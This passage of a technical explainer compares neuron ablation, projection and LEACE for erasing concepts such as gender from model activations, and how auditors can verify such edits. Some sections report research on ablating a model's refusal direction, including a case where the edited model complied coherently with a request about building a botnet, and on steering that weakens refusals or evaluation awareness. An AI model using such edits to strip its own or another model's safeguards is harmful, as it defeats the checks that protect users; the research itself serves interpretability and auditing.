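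The number of rounds is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it depends on how the method chooses directions. In the four-point example, projecting out *δ* erases the feature in one step, but the iterative method would have to remove the only remaining dimension in its second round, which would delete everything. On the word embeddings, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that iterative nullspace projection took 10 to 15 projections, while mean projection took one for male and female words, or two with the neutral words included. With all three groups, a linear classifier scored 34.1% after mean projection and 34.9% after the iterative method, close to the one-third expected from guessing.

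The iterative method did better on some other tests. For example, similarities between its edited embeddings correlated better with human judgments of word similarity (0.489 against 0.373). But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement when they followed mean projection with projections along random directions. The improvement therefore came from removing more dimensions and had nothing to do with gender.

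### Linear guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues aimed for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts the feature better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved that activations meet this condition exactly when every class has the same average activation.

A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation. If all the classes share the same average activation, the classifier's average output is therefore the same for each of them. Its outputs may still vary within a class, but under a convex loss, which includes the usual losses for training classifiers, this variation can't lower the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear classifier can use the difference to predict the class. For a yes/no feature, removing the difference between the two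 averages is therefore both necessary and sufficient, which is why mean projection works in one step.

"Better" here means lower loss, not higher accuracy. Suppose a readout gives −1, −1 and 2 on three inputs with the feature, and 1, 1 and −2 on three without it. Both groups average zero, so the feature is linearly guarded, but predicting that the feature is present whenever the readout is negative is correct for four of the six inputs.

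### LEACE

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. For a yes/no feature it replaces an activation *x* with

> *x*′ = *x* − *δ* × [*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*]

where *μ* is the overall average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.

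The fraction measures how strongly *x* shows the feature. Its weights, Σ⁻¹*δ*, are proportional to those of the linear probe with the smallest squared error. The denominator sets the scale so that the fraction's average differs by 1 between the two groups. On average, the formula subtracts one more *δ* from activations with the feature than from those without it, which makes the two groups' average activations equal. LEACE combines the two sources of directions described above by measuring the feature with a probe's weights and subtracting along the difference of means.

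In the four-point example, *μ* is (0, 0), the rows of Σ are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and Σ⁻¹*δ* is (−2, 2). The fraction works out to (*x*₂ − *x*₁)/2, and multiplying it by *δ* = (0, 2) gives (0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). LEACE therefore turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (*x*₁, *x*₁):

| Original | Feature | Projecting out *δ* | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | no | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | yes | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
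| (−1, −2) | no | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 1 |

Plain projection and LEACE both erase the feature, but LEACE changes the activations half as much. It deletes only the part of the second coordinate that can't be predicted from the first, whereas plain projection deletes the whole coordinate.

This projection is oblique, meaning that the points move along *δ* but land on a line that isn't at right angles to it. Linear guardedness only requires that the difference between the averages disappear. It doesn't specify the subspace where the activations must end up, so LEACE projects onto one that keeps them close to where they were. Earlier researchers assumed that an orthogonal projection must be best because it finds the nearest point in a given subspace. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain orthogonal projection is the special case of LEACE in which the average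 activation is zero and all dimensions are uncorrelated with equal variance, which is rarely true of real activations.

For features with more than two classes, LEACE first rescales the activations so that their variance is the same in every direction. It then finds their component in the subspace that covaries with the class labels, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. The shorter formula for yes/no labels follows because the covariance between the activations and the label is *δ* times the label's variance, as EleutherAI shows in a second post.

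Belrose and colleagues compared the two types of projection by removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models. They fitted the edits from the first layer to the last, since each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, and an orthogonal projection that removes the same linear information raised it to 3.24. Removing random subspaces of equal size left the loss at 0.69. The loss after orthogonal projection was worse than the 2.90 that would result from ignoring context and guessing tokens from their overall frequency. An analyst who used only the orthogonal projection would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

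An oblique projection can also make activations longer, which an orthogonal one never does. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). In some models this growth compounded over the layers until the output became NaN (not a number). Belrose and colleagues prevented this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance. Any such blend still guarantees linear guardedness.

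### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is exact for the data used to fit the edit and only approximate for other data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to image embeddings of celebrity faces and measured how well a linear classifier ranked images with an attribute above images without it. The score was exactly 0.5, which is chance, on the fitting data and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces, depending on the model. The gap can be wider for inputs of a new kind. In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026), LEACE mixed together sentences from the languages used to fit it, but sentences in other languages still clustered somewhat by language.

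The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole, not to groups within it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a linear classifier may be unable to recover gender from embeddings across all professions but still able to recover it among nurses. Belrose and colleagues' test on short biographies probably shows this effect. They measured how much more often a classifier identified the profession correctly for one gender than for the other. Erasing gender with LEACE cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by 2 points, but when they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158.

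He and colleagues prove that the problem is unavoidable when the feature correlates with the task. In their main case, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Most patients with a tube also have a collapsed lung, so the average difference between X-rays with and without a tube partly reflects the diagnosis. Removing this difference lowered a linear classifier's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Some information about tubes remained even when LEACE was fitted on the released embeddings. A linear classifier given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 at detecting tubes within the two diagnosis groups.

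Their alternative instead removes the average difference within each diagnosis group. It brought those two scores to about 0.5 and kept detection of collapsed lungs at 0.865, measured with separately fitted edits. But it gives up guardedness over the whole population, because the diagnosis itself still helps predict whether a patient has a tube. An engineer who wants to remove gender from a résumé screener faces the same choice if gender correlates with qualifications for the job.

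Finally, linear guardedness applies only to linear classifiers, and nonlinear ones can often still recover the feature. It also may not survive further training, which can move the information to directions that the edit doesn't cover.

### How many directions to remove

Linear guardedness requires removing one direction for a yes/no feature and at most *k* − 1 directions for a feature with *k* classes, because the *k* class averages have at most *k* − 1 independent differences. Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 parts of speech from one layer of Google's BERT by projecting out 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, almost half of the total, and a linear classifier still did better than guessing the most common class.

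The choice of method changed their conclusion about BERT. They repeated the edit at each layer and tested how well BERT could still fill in missing words. The damage peaked at layer 6 with the iterative method and at layer 11 with LEACE. The LEACE result is better evidence of where BERT relies on parts of speech, because the iterative method removes 360 dimensions, which does damage that has little to do with parts of speech.

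*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for removing information about a text's language. Removing 12 dimensions with LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from at least 99% to chance, whereas removing 128 dimensions with iterative nullspace projection left it at 37–50%.

Researchers who choose directions by training one probe after another have no theoretical rule for when to stop. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed at most 256 directions from models with 768 dimensions, and a newly trained probe fell to chance before that limit in only 4 of 16 cases. Stopping at a fixed number can therefore leave much of the feature in place, but raising the number removes more information about other features.

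Projecting out a fixed-size subspace also requires a control, because deleting dimensions can hurt a model whatever they represent. The control is usually a random subspace of the same size. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), for example, compares LEACE's single direction with one random direction, and a 20-dimensional iterative projection with 20 random directions. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, projecting out the fitted direction at every layer reduced the behaviour under study from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Projecting out a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23.

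Even the smallest edit that erases a concept can be destructive when the concept has very many dimensions. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats a whole second embedding as the concept to erase. If its covariance with the first embedding is an invertible matrix, LEACE must set the first embedding to zero. This is true even when the covariances are tiny, because guardedness requires them to be exactly zero.

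### Moving activations to a reference point

Plain projection sets an activation's component along *v* to zero, but a zero component doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is absent. Suppose the component along *v* = (0.6, 0.8) averages 9 without the feature and 13 with it. The activation (5, 10) has a component of 11, halfway between these averages. Projection moves it to (−1.6, 1.2), where its component is 0, far below both averages, and shrinks its length from about 11.2 to 2. This can cause the same spoofing in later layers as zeroing a neuron.

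The affine variant puts back a constant. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, use the average activation without the behaviour, *r*, as the reference point:

> *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + (*r*·*v*)*v* + *αδ*

Setting *α* = 0 gives every activation the component that is typical without the behaviour, while *α* = 1 gives it the component typical with the behaviour. In the example, *α* = 0 turns (5, 10) into (3.8, 8.4), whose component along the direction is 9. The affine edit erases as much as plain projection and differs from it only by a fixed vector, which a developer can add as a bias when making the edit permanent. Karvonen and Marks use the midpoint between demographic groups as their reference point. LEACE uses *μ*, which leaves the overall average of the activations unchanged.

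Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on refusal in ten models. Its advantage over plain projection was clearest in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is a recurrent language model (it processes text one token at a time) rather than a transformer. When they projected out the refusal direction and asked for a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, the model produced a string of digits, punctuation and word fragments. With the affine edit and *α* = 0, it complied in coherent sentences. After inspecting the activations, they concluded that plain projection had changed them far too much in this model, but not in Llama 2.

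This result comes from one model, and Arditi and colleagues had used plain projection successfully on a number of transformers, so a reference point isn't always necessary. But using one takes almost no extra work, and an auditor who doesn't may mistake a model broken by the projection for one that depended on the feature.

The affine edit didn't give full control either. In Llama 3 8B, refusal followed the setting most reliably at *α* = −0.5 and 1.5, somewhat beyond the two averages. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the estimated direction may be flawed or that projection may not erase refusal completely. In preliminary tests, erasing with LEACE, the smallest edit that prevents any linear classifier from detecting a feature, didn't help and often made control worse.

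## Side effects on other behaviour

Successfully removing a feature can still change unrelated behaviour. Ablating neurons and projecting out subspaces cause this damage in similar ways, and simple algebra shows where they differ.

### How the damage arises

Suppose another feature has the direction *d*, and later layers read it by taking the dot product of the activation with *d*. The two edits change that readout by

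> zeroing a neuron: −*s*(*v*·*d*)
>
> projecting out a direction: −(*h*·*v*)(*v*·*d*)

In the first line, *v* is the neuron's write vector and *s* is its activation. In the second, *v* is the removed direction, scaled to length one. Neither edit affects the other feature if *v* and *d* are perpendicular.

Zeroing a neuron and projecting out a direction *v* differ in the first factor. As with the dictionary features earlier, zeroing a neuron changes nothing on tokens where its activation *s* is zero. But if the neuron serves several features, zeroing it to remove one of them does harm whenever another of those features activates it. Projecting out *v* changes *h* on nearly every token, because the dot product *h*·*v* sums the contributions of all components and features along *v* and so is rarely zero.

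How much projection weakens another feature depends on how far the two directions overlap. If the activation consists only of the other feature, and the cosine similarity between the two directions is *c*, projection removes a fraction *c*² of that feature's readout. With a cosine of 0.5 the feature loses a quarter, and with 0.1 it loses 1%. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the loss is about 0.02%. Projecting out one direction therefore has little effect on most unrelated features, but the directions for related features, such as gender and parenthood, may overlap more.

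Removing a feature can also cause damage by pushing activations outside their usual range, which is the spoofing described earlier. Normalization adds to this because most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block processes it. In the earlier worked example, projection cut the vector's length from 11.2 to 2 but left the component perpendicular to the target unchanged at 2. If the next step rescales the activation to length one, that component becomes 1 instead of 0.18, more than five times its former strength. The effect is this large only when the removed component makes up most of the activation.

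### Both methods on the same small networks

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried both kinds of edit on networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network encodes an RGB colour as a four-dimensional unit vector, then reconstructs the colour from it. About 83 of some 96,000 training examples were labelled "red", and a term in the training objective pulled their vectors towards (1, 0, 0, 0). Another term drew vivid colours of every hue to the first two dimensions, where they formed a colour wheel with cyan opposite red.

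They then removed red in two ways. The first projects the red direction out of the scaled activation. The second permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the first dimension. Because the zeroing happens before the scaling step, the network stretches whatever remains back to length one.

A second design, with five dimensions, reserved the first dimension for red. Early in training, two further terms pushed all colours away from that dimension and from the direction opposite red. The table gives the rise in mean squared error for each edit, from a starting error of zero.

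| Colour | Red anchored: projection | Red anchored: weights zeroed | Dimension reserved: projection | Dimension reserved: weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, answering "middle grey" for pure red gives an error of 0.25, and answering with a random colour gives 0.33 on average. All four edits therefore destroyed most or all of the information about red.

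Zeroing the first dimension destroyed cyan, as the three-colour example at the start would suggest. Cyan lies near (−1, 0, 0, 0), so zeroing leaves almost nothing, and the scaling step stretches that remnant into an arbitrary colour. An ordinary projection should have destroyed cyan too, since it removes negative components as well as positive ones. Cyan probably survived because the projection was one-sided. Fraser and Wielopolski give the ordinary formula in their main text, but the detailed version in an appendix sets the strength of the edit to zero for any activation that points away from red. If the experiment used that version, the contrast in the cyan row is due more to the difference between one-sided and two-sided edits than to the difference between projecting and zeroing. When they projected out the whole plane of hues with a two-sided edit, errors rose for every hue, by 0.18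 for red and 0.26 for cyan, while black, grey and white stayed intact.

They also measured selectivity, as the share of the variation in error (R²) that a colour's similarity to red explains. Over 60 training runs, projection scored 0.95 ± 0.02 and zeroing weights scored 0.86 ± 0.15. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the projection score comes from networks where red was only anchored, the zeroing score comes from networks with a reserved dimension, and the two scores assume differently shaped curves. On the single network they selected from the first design, projection scored 0.99 and zeroing 0.37. On the one from the second design, both scored 0.98. Zeroing can therefore be as selective as projection when a dimension is reserved, but the wide spread in its scores shows that its selectivity depends heavily on the training run.

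A toy model this small can't show how often these conditions hold in a language model. Developers didn't reserve dimensions for concepts such as gender or refusal when training today's models, which store far more features than they have dimensions. Similarity is also harder to define between abstract concepts than between colours. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether their training method would work in a transformer, where residual connections might let a concept bypass the part of the network meant to hold it.

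### Neurons that carry both a stereotype and a fact

Gender is a natural test of shared neurons in language models, because it appears in them both as a fact and as a stereotype. "The sister is nice, isn't" calls for "she" because of what "sister" means. A model that continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" is relying on a stereotype. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a benchmark that separates factual from stereotypical gender, and asked whether ablating neurons can remove the stereotype without also removing the fact.

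They scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B by how much each contributes to stereotyped answers, and ablated the top 50. The figures below are the percentage of probability the model gives to the expected answer, rather than to the opposite gender or a neutral word such as "they".

| Model and replacement value | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, zero | 67.7 → 47.0 | 91.5 → 79.9 |
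| Llama-3.1-8B, mean | 67.7 → 61.5 | 91.5 → 88.2 |
| Olmo-7B, mean | 63.7 → 49.8 | 90.1 → 57.5 |

In Llama, the ablation reduced factual knowledge a little over half as much as it reduced the stereotype, whichever value replaced the activations. The gentler replacement did less damage mainly because its effects were weaker overall. In Olmo, the ablation reduced factual knowledge more than twice as much as it reduced the targeted stereotype.

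Two controls make shared neurons the likely explanation. Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed nothing. Zeroing neurons that ranked highly for stereotyped prompts but not for the other kinds had almost no effect and flipped no predictions. So largely the same neurons matter for the stereotype and the fact. Veloso and Schütze found the same overlap among the connections between components. The connections they identified for predicting gender from stereotypes were enough to reproduce the model's full performance at predicting it from pronouns.

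Zeroing the 50 neurons raised the probability of the neutral answer on stereotyped prompts from 3% to 29%. But on factual prompts, the model now preferred the opposite or the neutral answer in about 10% of cases, up from none. Testing only for bias would miss this damage. Some of the apparent improvement may not concern gender. On one set of stereotyped prompts, zeroing only five neurons in Olmo reduced the number of times pronouns appeared among the model's most likely next words from 308 to 130, and many verbs took their place. The test set has only 698 prompts, all in English, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

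Shared neurons also connect behaviours that developers want to adjust separately. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) studied small reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers trained some models for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both, then selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation for each objective. Of all the neurons selected for either helpfulness or harmlessness, about 50% were selected for both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same distribution over layers.

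In the models trained for both objectives, zeroing the shared neurons reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons specific to one objective reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points on either type of task. Part of this gap arises because an overlap of 50% makes the shared group about twice as large as each of the others, but that is unlikely to explain a drop more than eight times as large on harmlessness tasks. Ablating "harmlessness neurons" in such a model is therefore likely to change helpfulness too.

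### Overlapping directions and their limits as a warning

Changing a model along one direction can affect other behaviours, just as ablating a neuron can. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering a model towards other traits shifts its safety behaviour, which they attribute to overlap between the steering vectors and the subspace for refusal. In audits, suppressing a model's awareness that it is being evaluated can also weaken its refusals.

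An edit may not be safe even if its direction has a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested this kind of check on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They added steering vectors for about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another language model score the responses on 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and refusal. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a side effect. A typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random directions changed the scores by about 0.007.

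Cosine similarity between the vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction was not positively correlated with the measured effect on refusal, so a low similarity does not mean that refusal will be unaffected.

One reason is that side effects, unlike similarity, are not symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each one affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Another reason is that many side effects share a cause. A single pattern, roughly a shift between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

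These results show a limit of the algebra above, which describes only how an edit changes a readout at the same layer. Later layers process the changed activation in ways that the angle between two directions doesn't capture. Ong and colleagues tested only adding a vector. Later layers could spread the effects of projection in the same way, but those effects may differ in size.

### Dimensions with very large values

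In many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values, especially on the first token. These are an exception to the earlier argument that single coordinates mean little. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first describing such dimensions, in GPT-2 in 2021. *BERT Busters*, also from 2021, reported that disabling a handful of outlier dimensions severely disrupts a transformer. In 2024, Sun and colleagues studied the extreme values in larger language models and called them "massive activations".

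The size of massive activations varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces these activations to one layer. Residual connections then carry them to later layers, and they vary little from input to input.

Researchers disagree about whether these extreme activations are an accident of the architecture or serve a function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested this by training models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. The same outlier reappeared on the first token inside the new channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made it stronger, which suggests that it has a function. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language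 Models* (2026), which reviews the evidence, also treats extreme activations as working parts of the model. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to one, so a head with no useful information to retrieve must still attend to something, often the first token. Extreme activations and this "attention sink" tend to occur together, though they need not be the same thing.

Zeroing such a coordinate is therefore risky whichever feature the researcher wants to remove. Projection can also involve the coordinate unintentionally. Suppose the coordinate is 8,000 on some token and the estimated gender direction *v* has a weight of only 0.01 on it. The coordinate then contributes 80 to *h*·*v*, which could easily exceed the contribution of gender itself, and projection subtracts this extra 80*v* from the token's activation. Leaving the first token out of both the estimate and the edit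 should avoid much of this problem.

The large values also distort the choice of directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that one or two principal components explain 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models that have these values, whereas the other models need hundreds of components. Removing the leading component in such a layer may mostly remove the large values.

### Steering an edit around what must be kept

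Several methods can reduce this damage. Ablating to a reference point keeps activations in their normal range, and LEACE makes the smallest change needed to remove the feature. Training can also reserve a dimension for the feature in advance. Alternatively, researchers can specify which features to preserve and make the edit orthogonal to them.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, do this for image generators, from which they want to remove nudity and violence. The method combines dictionary features with projection:

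1. Find the dictionary features that respond most strongly to the unwanted content.
2. Subtract them from the activation, run the sparse autoencoder again, and note which harmless features change most. These are the "coupled" features.
3. Take the vector that step 2 subtracted and project out of it the subspace spanned by the coupled features' directions.
4. Subtract what is left of that vector, multiplied by a strength *λ*, from the original activation.

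In the earlier dictionary example, *d*₁ = (1, 0) is the unwanted feature, *d*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) is the wanted one, and *h* = 2*d*₁ + 5*d*₂ = (5, 4). Plain ablation subtracts (2, 0). The protected edit first removes the part of (2, 0) that lies along *d*₂, then subtracts the remainder, (1.28, −0.96), from *h*. The result is (3.72, 4.96), and its readout along *d*₂ is still 6.2. But the readout along *d*₁ falls only from 5 to 3.72, compared with 3 under plain ablation. To match plain ablation, the edit strength *λ* must rise from 1 to about 1.56. The more the two features overlap, the stronger the edit has to be, and if the unwanted direction lies entirely inside the protected subspace, the edit cannot remove it at any strength.

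The method protects a readout rather than the feature itself. In the example, the unwanted feature contributed 1.2 of the original readout of 6.2 because it overlaps with *d*₂. Plain ablation removes that contribution and leaves exactly 5*d*₂, while the protected edit keeps it. Which is better depends on whether later layers rely on the total or can separate the two features.

In images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector found 646 instances of nudity before any edit, 17 after direct suppression of the sensitive features and 5 after the protected edit. Shi and colleagues measured side effects with the Fréchet inception distance, which is zero when two sets of images have the same statistics. On ordinary prompts, the distance from the original model's images was 16.64 for direct suppression and 1.15 for the protected edit. However, the figures for direct suppression are identical to those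 they list for SNCE, an earlier method, so something other than the projection may account for part of the gap.

Even on these tests, 34.6% of the prompts in one adversarial set still produced unsafe images. The edit left some unwanted content when *λ* was below 3, and the images began to drift from the originals when it was above 3. The method also protects only the features that step 2 identifies, and a dictionary may lack some that matter. Shi and colleagues tested only image generators, so it is unknown whether the method would spare, for instance, factual gender in a language model.

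### Damage that standard tests miss

Researchers often support claims of little damage with scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests, which take little compute to run. He, Zou and colleagues (2026) show in *Less is MoE* that these scores can be misleading. They studied Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLP blocks and sends each token to a few of them. They used 128 maths problems to rank the 1.35 million neurons in these blocks by how sensitive the model's predictions are to each neuron's weights, and then zeroed the top 12.

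| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (multiple choice) | 59.8 | 56.7 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 30.7 | 23.6 |
| Writing code | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 13.0 | 1.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 35.9 | 0.8 |

The first row shows a loss of only three points, but the model could no longer do maths, and its few remaining correct answers on GSM8K were coincidences in garbled text. Attention to the first token had fallen by about 70% in the middle layers. The proposed explanation is that writing a long answer depends on stable attention at every step, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one token. Using maths problems for the ranking may also have contributed, but performance on code fell badly too. These 12 neurons have unusually large activations, though smaller than the massive activations described above.

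Tests in English can miss damage in other languages. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of adding a concept to the responses of two Gemma-2 models, including prompting and fine-tuning. When they added a difference-of-means vector in the smaller model, the concept's prominence rose by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and on average in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But the relevance of the answers fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency by 0.26 and 0.58. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods they compared across languages. A score that measures only correctness can even rise while the model stops replying in the user's language.

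The choice of tests also changes which method looks best. Some steering methods beat a well-written prompt on an older benchmark that checks only the target concept, relevance and fluency. When Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, no steering method had a stronger effect than the prompt without more side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, so a comparison at one strength can favour a method only because its effect is weaker. These experiments added concepts, and removing them could have a different mix of side effects.

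No test suite covers every behaviour that an edit might disturb, so it would help to predict which behaviours to check. Ong and colleagues used text from the unedited model to train probes for each behaviour and a model of how a change at one layer affects a later one. For side effects that the method flagged as major, it correctly predicted 68 to 78% of the time whether the behaviour would become stronger or weaker.

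## Checking whether the feature is gone

An auditor of an edited model has to check whether the developer made the edit they describe and whether it removed the feature. The auditor can answer the first question with simple arithmetic, both for ablated neurons and for projected-out subspaces. Answering the second requires labelled data and classifiers, and the result holds only for the data and classifiers the auditor tried.

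### A list of ablated units

After a permanent ablation, the developer can give the auditor the edited weights and a list of the ablated neurons by layer and number. The auditor checks that the write vector of every listed neuron is zero. To confirm that the developer didn't also retrain other parts of the model, the auditor needs the original checkpoint, so they can subtract its weights from the edited ones and check that nothing else changed. A temporary ablation doesn't change the weights, so the auditor needs the code that applies it.

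A developer can also delete a dimension instead of zeroing its weights. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that the two edits have the same effect on the output, but that deletion hides that there was anything to remove. They expect the deleted concept to leave a detectable imprint on the remaining dimensions.

Even a complete and accurate list doesn't show that the other units are free of the feature. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that separates function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it had a negligible effect on the model's predictions (less than 0.001 nats), although the model does use the distinction. The paper attributes this to units duplicating one another, as the six neurons for "an" do. It recommends ablating the feature's direction, which removes the feature from all the units at once.

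Ablation may have a negligible effect because many units hold copies of the same feature, or because the feature is a joint pattern that no unit holds alone. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) distinguishes these cases by counting the independent directions needed to reproduce a block's computation, which are few for copies and many for joint patterns. In the model it studies, the count rises with depth, reaching about 256 in layers 9 and 10, while redundancy falls from 183-fold to 14-fold. A developer could in principle ablate every copy, but removing a joint pattern would require ablating many units that also serve other functions.

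After unit ablation, the auditor should run the edited model on labelled examples and train a new probe on its activations, as they would after a projection. If the new probe can still detect the feature, the list of ablated units was incomplete.

### Does the ablation carry over to another dictionary?

When the ablated units are dictionary features, the list can't be interpreted without the dictionary. An auditor without it might train a new sparse autoencoder on the same activations and look for the same features there. In Li's experiment on image models, which tests how well this works, 12 to 70% of ablations had nearly the same effect as their counterparts.

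For each of three settings, Li trained five dictionaries that differed only in their random seed and sampled 128 features from each. A matching procedure paired every feature with exactly one feature in each other dictionary so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. Li then ablated the feature and its match separately and compared the resulting changes in the image model's output:

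> output error = ‖change from the match − change from the original‖² / ‖change from the original‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A match that causes the same change at half the strength has an error of 0.5² = 0.25, so it just passes.

| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed in all four other dictionaries, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 50 |
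| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, dictionary half the size | 1,790 | 368 |

Pairs are unlikely to pass by chance. No pair passed when the second dictionary kept its random initial directions, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches. But pairs with similar directions can still fail. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had cosine similarities above 0.7 for both reading and writing directions, and 208 of them failed. Two features can write in the same direction and still be active on different parts of an image.

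Not many of the failing pairs passed when Li replaced the single match with a weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary. The number of passing pairs rose from 304 to 345 in the first setting and by similar amounts in the others.

Comparing what the two features add at the edited layer is a faster test because it doesn't require running the later layers. In layer 6 of DINOv2, it took 0.01 seconds per pair instead of 1.08, and it gave the wrong answer for 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs, depending on the settings. One of these mistakes persisted on new images. That pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer, which passes, and 0.451 at the output, which fails. The faster test is good enough for screening, but an auditor should run the full one for any edit that matters.

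These results come from image models, and the pass rate varied so much between settings that it is hard to guess the rate for a language model. The results do show that an auditor usually needs the developer's own dictionary to reproduce an edit.

Groups of features may carry over better than single features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains that a dictionary can split one concept into several features, so ablating one of them understates how widely the model represents the concept. In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) studied a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. They trained dictionaries in three configurations with three seeds each, and ablated all the features that tracked a given physical quantity.

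When Neeraj and Sarkar ablated the features for a jet's mass, accuracy fell in all nine dictionaries, by 3.9 to 9.1 percentage points. Ablating random groups of the same size and similar strength lowered it by 0.5 to 1.7 points on average. Across all the quantities tested, eight of the twelve effects found with the first seed appeared with at least one of the other two. But at most 15% of the features in a replicated group had a close counterpart in another seed's group. The subspaces these groups spanned mostly agreed, so a claim about a group is closer to a claim about a subspace than to one about individual features.

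An auditor with access to the original model can avoid matching dictionaries. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), a study of image generators, trains its dictionaries on the original model and applies them unchanged to the edited one to see which of the concept's features still respond. It then tests whether adding directions taken from the original model brings the concept back more readily than adding comparable control directions.

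### Checking a projection

An auditor can check a projection exactly. If the columns of *U* are an orthonormal basis for the subspace and the developer projected it out at some layer, then *U*ᵀ*h*′ = 0 for every activation at that layer, apart from rounding error. If the developer edited the weights instead, *U*ᵀ*W*′ must be zero for every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream. With the original weights, the auditor can also confirm that the developer changed nothing else by checking that *W* − *W*′ = *UU*ᵀ*W*.

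Other versions of projection need a different check. If the projection uses a reference point *r*, *U*ᵀ*h*′ should equal *U*ᵀ*r* instead of zero. For LEACE with a yes/no feature, *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x*′ − *μ*), which is the output of the probe inside LEACE's formula, must be zero.

A random *U* would also pass all these checks, because they confirm only that nothing is left inside the subspace, not that the subspace contained the feature. The developer estimated *U* from labelled activations, so the auditor needs those activations to reproduce *U* and separate labelled activations to test it.

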